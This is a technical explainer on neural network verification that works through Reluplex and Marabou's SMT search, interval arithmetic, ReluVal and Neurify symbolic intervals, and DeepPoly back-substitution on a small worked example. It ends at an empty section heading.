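# Symbolic intervals and DeepPoly back-substitution in Marabou and other SMT-based neural network verifiers

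## Verification by search and why neuron bounds matter

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, not just on a sample of test inputs. A verifier takes a network and a property, usually of the form "if the input lies in this region, then the output meets this condition". It returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. Marabou, a verifier built mainly at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats verification as a problem in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the branch of automated reasoning that decides whether a logical formula over a domain such as the real numbers has a solution.

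Marabou descends from Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 small networks. Each takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input in a continuous space. Reluplex could prove, for instance, that 42 of the networks never give "clear of conflict" the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

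### A network as a set of constraints

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, called its pre-activation, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), to get its post-activation. Reluplex and Marabou use a separate variable for each of these two values, so a neuron becomes one linear equation and one constraint y = max(0, x).

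The ReLU constraint has two linear pieces, or phases. In the active phase, x ≥ 0 and y = x; in the inactive phase, x ≤ 0 and y = 0. Verification is hard because the phases are not known in advance. If they were known for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, which linear programming handles efficiently.

To turn a property into a satisfiability query, the verifier adds two constraints to the network's equations and ReLUs: the input lies in the region of interest, and the output *violates* the desired condition. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) write these two constraints as P_in ∧ ¬P_out in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. If some assignment of values to the variables meets every constraint, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input part of that assignment is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT)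 and the property holds.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier, in their definition, never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Reluplex has both properties on paper (rounding errors in the implementation are another matter), and completeness comes at a price. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by translating a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A logical clause with three literals q1, q2, q3, each 0 or 1, becomes the expression

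1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU per clause is enough, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and nobody expects one. With n ReLUs there are 2^n combinations of phases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

### Searching through the phases

Brute-force search solves a linear program for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Katz and colleagues judged this practical only for very small networks. Reluplex instead delays splitting ReLUs into cases for as long as possible.

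Reluplex is based on the simplex method, which keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable. The current values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. At each step, simplex picks a variable that is out of bounds, moves it back inside, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can make the change needed to bring it back without leaving its own bounds, the constraints are infeasible. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's input x and output y to temporarily violate y = max(0, x). Once all variables are within bounds, it looks for a ReLU that violates this equation and repairs it by changing either x or y.

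Katz and colleagues give an example with one input in [0, 1] and two hidden ReLUs, and ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. Simplex raises the output to 0.5 and, to keep the equations true, also raises the first ReLU's post-activation to 0.5. Its pre-activation is still 0, which violates the ReLU constraint, so Reluplex raises the pre-activation to 0.5. That change forces the input to 0.5 and the second ReLU's pre-activation to −0.5. All constraints now hold, so Reluplex returns SAT without having had to choose a phase for either ReLU.

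But a repair can push another variable out of bounds, and correcting that variable can break the same ReLU again. In the 2017 experiments, Reluplex counted the repairs to each ReLU and, when the count reached five, performed a case split, adding the bound x ≥ 0 (active) in one branch and x ≤ 0 (inactive) in the other. These splits form a tree in which each node, or search state, is the original query plus the splits made to reach it.

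Splitting guarantees that the procedure ends. Each split fixes the phase of one ReLU for the rest of its branch, so no path can contain more splits than the network has ReLUs. Once every phase is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and simplex (with a suitable rule for choosing variables) decides them in finitely many steps. The query is SAT if any leaf is SAT, and UNSAT otherwise.

Marabou still follows this outline. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a tutorial by Isac (2026), describes a loop that looks for an assignment with a linear programming solver. If there is none, the loop closes the branch. Otherwise it checks the ReLUs and splits if the check fails. The repair step, however, has changed. Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that Reluplex can cycle between repairs and simplex calls until a split breaks the cycle. Their replacement, DeepSoI, uses min(y − x, y) to measure how far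 each ReLU is from being satisfied, adds up these errors, and uses a convex solver with a randomized search over phases to push the total towards zero. An assignment with a total of zero is a genuine counterexample. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), DeepSoI is now the default procedure at each search state. It is better at finding solutions that exist, but for an UNSAT query the search still has to close every branch, and there the numeric bounds on the neurons matter a great deal.

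### What a bound saves

Suppose the verifier has computed bounds l and u on a neuron's pre-activation x that hold for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active and y = max(0, x) simplifies to y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is fixed and the search never needs to split on it. Only a ReLU with l < 0 < u remains unfixed. Each newly fixed ReLU halves the worst-case number of phase combinations.

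In Katz and colleagues' experiments, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds often fixed all the rest. The hardest proof they completed concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. It took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks, and four more networks timed out. The maximum nesting depth averaged 47 out of a possible 300, and searching a tree of full depth would have been infeasible.

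The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three of eight simple ACAS Xu queries in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. Judging by its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it needed them. Reluplex solved all eight queries, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Bounds can also end a branch. If a variable's derived lower bound exceeds its upper bound, no assignment can satisfy the constraints at that search state. Reluplex then undoes the last split and tries the other branch, or returns UNSAT if there was no split to undo. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. For example, if there are eight nested splits and the contradiction already followed from the fifth, it drops the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

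A less obvious benefit concerns the ReLUs that stay unfixed. The convex solver cannot work with max(0, x) directly, so it uses a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that contains the ReLU's graph and some extra points besides. The version in the sum-of-infeasibilities paper is a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The third constraint depends on l and u. The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter and rules out many of the spurious solutions that would otherwise force a split.

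For these reasons, the complete search in that paper tightens bounds at every search state before it calls the convex solver. Katz and colleagues note that ordinary simplex implementations tighten bounds sparingly because of the overhead, but argue that the extra computation is worthwhile for problems with ReLUs because it eliminates splits. Reluplex derived bounds from one linear equation at a time and ran a thorough pass over all the equations only once every few thousand simplex steps. The benefit to a verifier depends on how tight the bounds are, and the method that needs the least computation can produce very loose ones.

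### Interval bounds on a small network

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduce their method, DeepPoly, on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and its neurons compute

- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6
- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
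- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1.

The original has a second output, and the question is which of the two is larger. The simpler question here is whether x11 can reach 5.2. The largest possible value of x11 is 5, at x1 = x2 = 1, so the query "x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], and x11 ≥ 5.2" is UNSAT. The verifier has to establish this without knowing the maximum in advance.

Interval arithmetic is the most direct way to get bounds. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its variable and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the constant. For the upper bound, it swaps the two. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if its input lies between l and u, its bounds are max(0, l) and max(0, u). Liu and colleagues note that many verification methods,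 including Reluplex, need node-wise bounds of this sort.

For x3 this gives a lower bound of −1 − 1 = −2 and an upper bound of 1 + 1 = 2. For x4 = x1 − x2 the bounds are −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − (−1) = 2. Both ReLUs then turn [−2, 2] into [0, 2]. The bounds are 0 + 0 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 4 for the sum x7, and 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2 for the difference x8. Here are the results for the whole network, next to the ranges of values the neurons can actually take.

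| Neuron | Definition | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | ReLU(x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | ReLU(x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | ReLU(x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |

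The bounds show that x7 is never negative, so the ReLU between x7 and x9 is active. This leaves three unfixed ReLUs and 8 phase combinations instead of 16. The bounds don't answer the query, though, because the requirement x11 ≥ 5.2 and the bound x11 ≤ 7 still allow any value in [5.2, 7]. Any upper bound below 5.2 would have given UNSAT immediately.

On a network this small, running the arithmetic backwards from the output also works. If x11 ≥ 5.2 and x10 ≤ 2, then x9 and x7 are both at least 2.2, so x5 and x6 must each be at least 0.2. Hence x3 and x4 are both positive, their ReLUs are active, and x7 equals x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2, contradicting the lower bound of 2.2. This method depends on each sum having only two terms. The hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network average 50 neurons, and the other 49 terms in a sum can usually vary enough to meet a requirement like this one without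 constraining the remaining term. Tight bounds computed forwards from the inputs are much more generally useful.

The forward bounds in the table are exact up to x6, and the first error is the upper bound of 4 for x7. For x7 to reach 4, x5 and x6 would both have to be 2 at the same input. But x5 = 2 only when x1 = x2 = 1, where x4 = 0 and so x6 = 0. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it adds the ranges of x5 and x6 without tracking that both neurons depend on x1 and x2. This addition causes the whole error at the output. With 2 in place of 4 for x7, the same arithmetic gives x11 ≤ 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is exact. In a deeper network, later weights would multiply the excess, and each later sum could add more.

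Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds even without ReLUs. The sum x3 + x4 equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so it stays within [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. A method that kept each neuron as a linear expression in x1 and x2, and put in numbers only at the end, would bound this sum exactly. It could not represent x5 exactly, because max(0, x1 + x2) is not linear, so it would have to choose a linear substitute.

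## Symbolic intervals in ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal and Neurify, two verifiers from Columbia University, represent each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs and substitute numbers only when needed. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* as a way to verify networks without an SMT solver. Neurify, from the same group and year, mainly changed the treatment of unfixed ReLUs, where ReluVal lost most of its precision.

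### Expressions instead of numbers

Each neuron gets two symbolic bounds, which are linear expressions L and U. For any input in the region, the neuron's value is at least L and at most U. The pair [L, U] is a symbolic interval. For the first layer of weighted sums, L and U are the same expression. They differ only after an unfixed ReLU.

To pass a layer of weights W and constants b, the verifier splits the weights by sign. Write W⁺ for the matrix with only the positive weights and W⁻ for the one with only the negative weights. Then

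L_new = W⁺·L + W⁻·U + b

U_new = W⁺·U + W⁻·L + b.

A negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, so the lower and upper expressions swap. For x8 = x5 − x6 in the running example, the new lower expression is the lower expression of x5 minus the upper expression of x6. Interval arithmetic follows the same rule with numbers, but with expressions, the terms in each input can be collected and some cancel.

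The verifier computes a numeric bound by concretization, replacing each input with the worst-case end of its range, which depends on the sign of the input's coefficient. Since each input now occurs only once in the expression, it can't take both endpoint values at the same time.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a toy network that steers an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are an intruder's distance x in [4, 6] and angle of approach y in [1, 5]. Two hidden ReLUs receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and the network's steering angle is the first ReLU's output minus the second's. The property to verify is that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

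Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the one hidden neuron and [5, 11] for the other, so the output lies in [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22] and the property stays unproven. As with x7 in the running example, the upper bound combines extremes that occur at different inputs. With expressions, both ReLUs are active, since both sums are positive throughout the region, and the output is

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

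which ranges over [6, 16]. That range is exact, and the property holds.

Each symbolic bound needs a coefficient for every input. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a layer's lower expressions form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input, plus a column for the constants, and its upper expressions form another. If a layer has m neurons, the layer before it has k, and the network has d inputs, computing the weighted sums takes about 2·m·k·(d + 1) multiplications, compared with 2·m·k for plain intervals. For two neighbouring hidden layers of ACAS Xu, with 50 neurons each and five network inputs, that means 30,000 multiplications instead of 5,000. For a 784-pixel image, symbolic intervals take 785 times as many multiplications as plain intervals. The computation is still a single pass through the network, and nothing in it grows exponentially.

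### ReluVal's rule

ReluVal concretizes both expressions of a neuron's pre-activation and then acts on the result:

- If the minimum of L is at least 0, the ReLU is active, and both expressions pass through unchanged.
- If the maximum of U is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive, and both expressions become 0.
- Otherwise the ReLU is unfixed. The lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression passes through if its minimum is at least 0, and if not, ReluVal replaces it by its maximum, a constant.

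The bounds for an unfixed ReLU are valid because its output is never negative and never exceeds the largest value U can take. If U is never negative, U itself is an upper bound on max(0, x). Wang and colleagues also argue that ReluVal's output range always lies within the one from plain interval arithmetic.

However, it can easily do no better, because a constant has no connection to the inputs, so nothing later in the network can cancel against it. *ReluDiff* (2020), which presents a method for comparing two similar networks, gives an example. For an input x in [−1, 1], the difference 2.1x − 2x simplifies to 0.1x, which symbolic intervals bound exactly as [−0.1, 0.1]. With a ReLU around each term, the true range of max(0, 2.1x) − max(0, 2x) is [0, 0.1]. But both ReLUs are unfixed, so their ranges become the constants [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and the computed range of the difference becomes [−2,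 2.1].

In the running example, the pre-activations x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so both first-layer ReLUs are unfixed and their expressions can be negative. ReluVal therefore bounds x5 and x6 by the constants 0 and 2. No later expression contains x1 or x2, so the rest of the calculation is ordinary interval arithmetic. This again gives x11 in [1, 7], which leaves the query x11 ≥ 5.2 open.

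### Bisecting the inputs

When a bound is too loose, ReluVal splits the input region into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately. More ReLUs are always active or always inactive within a smaller box, so ReluVal can keep more symbolic expressions, and the constant bounds it still uses are closer together. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box to check whether that point is a counterexample. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess width of the interval bounds shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes.

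In the running example, ReluVal can prove the query UNSAT by bisecting x2. The lower half, x2 in [−1, 0], gives x11 ≤ 5. The upper half gives a bound of 6, and its own halves give 5 for [0, 0.5] and 5.5 for [0.5, 1]. After four bisections, the last piece is x2 in [0.875, 1], with a bound of 5.125, and all five pieces are below 5.2. Bisecting x1 instead would not prove the query UNSAT, however many times ReluVal did it, because the piece containing x1 = 1 would keep its upper bound of 7.

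The choice of which input to bisect therefore matters. ReluVal bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input, treating the slope of an unfixed ReLU as anything between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each input's largest possible derivative by the width of that input's range and bisects the input with the highest product. In this example, the derivative bounds are [0, 3] for x1 and [−1, 2] for x2, so ReluVal's heuristic leads it to bisect x1 first, which is a poor choice.

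The same derivatives can tighten the bound in this example, though. If a derivative never changes sign, the output is monotonic in that input, so only the two ends of the input's range need checking. Since x11 never falls as x1 rises, its maximum occurs at x1 = 1. With x1 set to 1, both first-layer ReLUs are active, x7 is exactly 2, and x8 is 2·x2, which is at most 2. The bound on x11 drops to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

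Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on fifteen ACAS Xu properties. The speed-up varied widely, with a median of 107 in the table of results. On one property ReluVal was 24,580 times faster, while on another both tools needed more than 30 hours. The property on which Reluplex spent about 110 hours, with four networks still undecided, took ReluVal about four hours for all 45 networks. ReluVal can process its boxes in parallel, so these ratios reflect more than the quality of its bounds. Comparing ReluVal with bisection on plain intervals tests the bounds more directly. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by 49% and the running time by 99.99%.

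ACAS Xu suits this method because it has only five inputs. An image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. On a network that classifies these digits, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe against changes of up to 1 in each pixel value, but only 721 against changes of up to 2.

### Neurify's sloped bounds

Neurify keeps an expression alive through an unfixed ReLU by scaling it instead of dropping it. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this symbolic linear relaxation. Suppose first that the pre-activation is a single expression E with range [l, u], where l < 0 < u. The post-activation then gets the bounds

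lower: u/(u − l) · E

upper: u/(u − l) · (E − l).

The lower and upper expressions have the same slope, λ = u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. The upper expression is the lower one shifted up by −λ·l.

To see that the bounds are valid, let z be the value of E at some input. For the lower bound, if z ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and λz ≤ z because λ is less than 1. If z < 0, the ReLU outputs 0, and λz is negative. For the upper bound, the line λ(z − l) equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u, so it joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. Because the graph bends upwards at zero, it stays on or below this line between those ends.

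Other slopes also work. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) explains that a lower line a·z is valid for any slope a from 0 to 1, and an upper line a·(z − l) is valid for any a from u/(u − l) to 1. DeepPoly, for instance, uses a lower line with a slope of either 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues justify Neurify's choice by its worst-case error. Both of its lines are at most −ul/(u − l) away from the ReLU. The upper line reaches this error at z = 0, and the lower line reaches it at z = l and z = u. No upper line can have a smaller worst-case error, because any line that is at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u is at least −ul/(u − l) at z = 0. A lower line must be at most 0 at z = 0, so its error is at least −ul/(u − l) at one end or the other. With l = −2 and u = 2, the worst error is 1, whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound of 2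 is off by 2 wherever the ReLU is inactive.

Neurify's rule also tightens the bounds in the *ReluDiff* example. The slope is 1/2 for both ReLUs, which gives max(0, 2.1x) the bounds 1.05x and 1.05x + 1.05, and max(0, 2x) the bounds x and x + 1. Their difference lies between 0.05x − 1 and 0.05x + 1.05, and so within [−1.05, 1.1]. This interval is about half as wide as [−2, 2.1], but still much wider than the true range, [0, 0.1].

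### When the two expressions have different ranges

After the first layer with unfixed ReLUs, a neuron's L and U are usually different expressions with different ranges. Neurify calculates a separate slope for each expression from that expression's own range, rather than using one slope for both based on the overall range from the minimum of L to the maximum of U. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) calls this approach separate relaxations.

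This is valid because a ReLU never decreases. If L ≤ z ≤ U, then max(0, L) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, U), so it's enough to put one line below max(0, L) and another above max(0, U). An unfixed ReLU, where L can be negative and U can be positive, has four cases.

| Range of L | Range of U | New lower expression | New upper expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| never positive | partly negative | 0 | U shifted and scaled |
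| never positive | never negative | 0 | U unchanged |
| partly positive | partly negative | L scaled | U shifted and scaled |
| partly positive | never negative | L scaled | U unchanged |

Where the table says "unchanged", the upper expression goes through the ReLU with no new error, even though the ReLU itself is unfixed.

Three of the four cases occur in the running example. For x5 and x6, the lower and upper expressions are still identical before the ReLU and range over [−2, 2], so the slope is 1/2. The ReLU from x7 to x9 receives the lower expression x1, which ranges over [−1, 1], and the upper expression x1 + 2, which is always positive. Neurify halves the lower expression and keeps the upper one unchanged. The ReLU from x8 to x10 receives the lower expression x2 − 1, which is never positive, and the upper expression x2 + 1, which is never negative. Neurify replaces the lower expression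 with 0 and keeps the upper one unchanged.

| Neuron | Lower expression | Upper expression | Neurify's bounds | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | (x1 + x2)/2 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | (x1 − x2)/2 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x1 | x1 + 2 | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | x2 − 1 | x2 + 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x1/2 | x1 + 2 | [−0.5, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x10 | 0 | x2 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
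| x11 | x1/2 + 1 | x1 + x2 + 4 | [0.5, 6] | [1, 7] |

The upper bound of x7 falls from 4 to 3 because x2 has opposite signs in the expressions for x5 and x6 and cancels in their sum. This lowers the upper bound of x11 from 7 to 6. Using one slope for both expressions of x9, and one for both expressions of x10, would also give x11 an upper bound of 6, but its lower bound would be −0.75 instead of 0.5.

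### Lower bounds that are worse than intervals

Several of Neurify's lower bounds in the table are looser than those from interval arithmetic. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens because the scaled lower expression can be negative, although the output of a ReLU never is. For x5, the expression (x1 + x2)/2 falls to −1 when x1 = x2 = −1, where the true value is 0. The line with the smallest worst-case error therefore does not always give the best bound for verification. A flat lower bound of 0 on x5 and x6 would have given a tighter lower bound on x7.

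The interval bound x7 ≥ 0 fixes the ReLU between x7 and x9, but Neurify's expressions give only x7 ≥ −1. A verifier that relied on those expressions alone might split on this ReLU unnecessarily during the search.

The remedy is to compute both interval and symbolic bounds and keep, for each neuron, the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. Both ranges contain every value the neuron can take, so their overlap does too, and the interval calculation adds very little computation compared with the symbolic one. In the example, this gives x7 in [0, 3] and x11 in [1, 6].

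The verifier has to make this comparison at every neuron. If the bound x7 ≥ 0 shows that the ReLU is active, the verifier passes the expression x1 through unscaled, and the lower expression for x11 becomes x1 + 1, whose minimum is 0. The tighter bound on x7 has therefore loosened the bound on x11. Interval arithmetic at x11, with x9 ≥ 0 and x10 ≥ 0, restores the lower bound of 1.

On larger networks, the sloped bounds were a clear improvement overall. Using 100 images and five sizes of pixel change, Wang and colleagues found that the average output ranges of three MNIST classifiers were 44% to 49% as wide with sloped bounds as with plain interval arithmetic. They also report that Neurify's rule cut, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's rule did.

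### Splitting neurons with a linear solver

Neurify splits on neurons instead of bisecting the input, so its search looks much more like Reluplex's. It ranks the ReLUs that needed a sloped bound by how strongly they can influence the output, then splits the top one into branches with pre-activation above 0 and at most 0. In each branch, it gives a linear programming solver the branch condition, the input region, and the violated property written in terms of the output's symbolic bounds.

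If the solver finds no solution in either branch, the property holds. If it finds one, Neurify runs the real network on that input. If the output violates the property, Neurify reports a counterexample. Otherwise, the violation comes from the relaxation, and Neurify splits another ReLU. Once it has split every relaxed ReLU, no approximation remains.

That description treats the pre-activation as one expression. In deeper layers it has two, L and U, so the split in Liu and colleagues' version of the algorithm has a third branch for when L is at most 0 and U is at least 0. In that branch, L becomes 0 and U stays unchanged, so neither needs a sloped bound.

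Two splits are enough to verify the running example. When x3 ≤ 0, x5 is 0 and the bound on x11 falls to 3, which verifies that branch. When x3 > 0, x5 equals x1 + x2, but the bound remains 6. The solver can then return x1 = x2 = 1 as a counterexample, which is spurious because the network's actual output there is 5. Splitting this branch again on x4 gives a bound of 5 on both sides, which verifies them. This makes three branches in total, while bisecting x2 takes five boxes.

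This change made a large difference for networks with many inputs. Wang and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs on 100 images. For changes of up to 5 per pixel, the sloped bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and the splits reduced that to 12. At 10 per pixel, 90 images remained undecided even with splits. At 25, violations had become easy to find, so Neurify produced counterexamples for 55 images and left 45 undecided, but it proved none safe. Neurify was also limited to small changes on the largest network in the experiments, a self-driving model with 10,276 ReLUs. It proved five of ten test images safe for changes of up to 1 per pixel, and none at 5.

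On ACAS Xu, Neurify's reported average speed-up over ReluVal is a factor of 20, with individual properties ranging from slightly slower to 45 times faster. The often-quoted factor of 5,000 over Reluplex is harder to interpret, because it appears as an average in the Neurify paper's introduction and as a maximum in its experiments section, while the results table has entries from about 8 to 148,872. Reluplex is also a 2017 prototype, and verifiers have advanced since then. α,β-CROWN, the tool to which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) contributes, won VNN-COMP 2024, the field's verification competition.

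### One neuron at two values

Neurify's bound of 6 on x11 is still 1 too high because its forward pass doesn't cancel x6. If the ReLUs after x7 and x8 are both active, then x9 + x10 equals (x5 + x6) + (x5 − x6) = 2·x5. The upper expression of x5 then gives x11 ≤ x1 + x2 + 3, which is at most 5. But Neurify replaces x6 with bounds before it adds x9 and x10. It uses the upper bound, (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, in the upper expression of x7 and the lower bound, (x1 − x2)/2, in the upper expression of x8. These bounds differ by 1, and that difference remains in the sum.

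Kern and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of forward symbolic intervals. Writing everything in terms of the inputs ensures that no input takes two values at once, but a hidden neuron still can. Back-substitution avoids the problem by keeping hidden neurons as variables until their coefficients have been added up. This requires more passes through the network, and the number of passes grows with the square of the number of layers.

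## DeepPoly and back-substitution

DeepPoly expresses each neuron in terms of the neurons in the preceding layer. To compute numeric bounds for a neuron, it starts from that neuron's expression and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the network's inputs. Neurify instead carries expressions in the inputs forwards through the network.

### What DeepPoly stores

Singh and colleagues give every neuron two concrete bounds and two symbolic bounds, which are linear expressions in terms of earlier neurons. For a weighted sum, both symbolic bounds are the neuron's equation, so if x7 = x5 + x6, both are x5 + x6 and no precision is lost. For a post-activation neuron, the symbolic bounds use no variable except the neuron's pre-activation x. Both are x if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive.

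Only an unfixed ReLU forces an approximation. Suppose its pre-activation x has the concrete bounds l < 0 < u. DeepPoly bounds the post-activation y from above by the line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Neurify uses the same upper line when the pre-activation is a single expression. No other valid upper line is lower anywhere on [l, u], because every valid one must lie on or above this line's endpoints at l and u. The two methods differ in their choice of λ for the lower bound y ≥ λx. Any λ from 0 to 1 is valid, and no single choice is always best.

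Keeping both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would be more precise, but the number of expressions would grow exponentially. With two lower bounds each for x5 and x6, the sum x7 would have four: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. A neuron with p positive weights could have 2^p lower bounds, which is over 33 million for p = 25. DeepPoly therefore keeps one lower bound per ReLU.

### Choosing the lower line

Singh and colleagues choose the λ that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. The vertical gap between them is −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u, and it changes linearly in between. The area is the width of the interval times the average gap:

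A(λ) = (u − l)/2 · (u − λ(u + l)).

Since the area is linear in λ, it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If u > −l, the area shrinks as λ grows, so DeepPoly sets λ = 1. If u < −l, it sets λ = 0. When u = −l, every slope gives the same area, and DeepPoly sets λ = 0.

For a pre-activation in [−1, 3], the area is 6 with λ = 0 and 2 with λ = 1. Neurify's lower line is parallel to the upper one, with slope 3/4, and gives an area of 3. The rule picks the line that the ReLU follows on most of its range, which is y = x when the range is mostly positive and y = 0 when it is mostly negative.

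The post-activation's concrete bounds are λl and u. With λ = 1 and the range [−1, 3], the stored lower bound is −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues warn against changing it to 0, because DeepPoly requires the concrete bounds to cover everything the symbolic bounds allow, and y ≥ x allows −1. A verifier can still store the tighter bound of 0 separately.

### Back-substitution step by step

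To find a concrete upper bound for a neuron, DeepPoly proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the neuron's upper expression.
2. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient by its upper expression, and each variable that has a negative coefficient by its lower expression.
3. Add up the coefficients of each variable that now appears.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only network inputs remain.
5. Concretize the result.

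For a lower bound, the method starts with the lower expression and swaps "upper" and "lower" throughout. It must process the layers in order because the line for a ReLU depends on the concrete bounds of its pre-activation.

In the running example, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2]. This is a tie under the area rule, so x5 and x6 get a lower bound of 0 and upper lines with slope 1/2. For the upper bound of x7, both coefficients in x5 + x6 are positive, so DeepPoly uses both upper lines:

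x5 + x6 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

For the upper bound of x8 = x5 − x6, the coefficient of x6 is negative, so its lower bound of 0 goes in:

x5 − x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 − 0 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

The lower bounds are 0 for x7 and −2 for x8. The ReLU after x7 is therefore active, and the one after x8 is unfixed with another tie. The complete set of bounds is:

| Neuron | Lower expression | Upper expression | Concrete bounds |
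|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |

Computing the upper bound of x11 takes four replacement steps. The last column below shows the bound DeepPoly would get if it stopped at each stage and substituted the concrete bounds of the remaining variables.

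| Variables left | Upper expression for x11 | Bound if concretized here |
|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 6 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 6 |
| x3, x4 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 6 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

Only the last step lowers the upper bound below 6. Before that step, the expression allows x3 and x4 to both be 2, which would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2 at the same input. The final bound of 5.5 is tighter than Neurify's 6 and the 7 from interval arithmetic, but it does not settle the query x11 ≥ 5.2.

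### Why the direction matters

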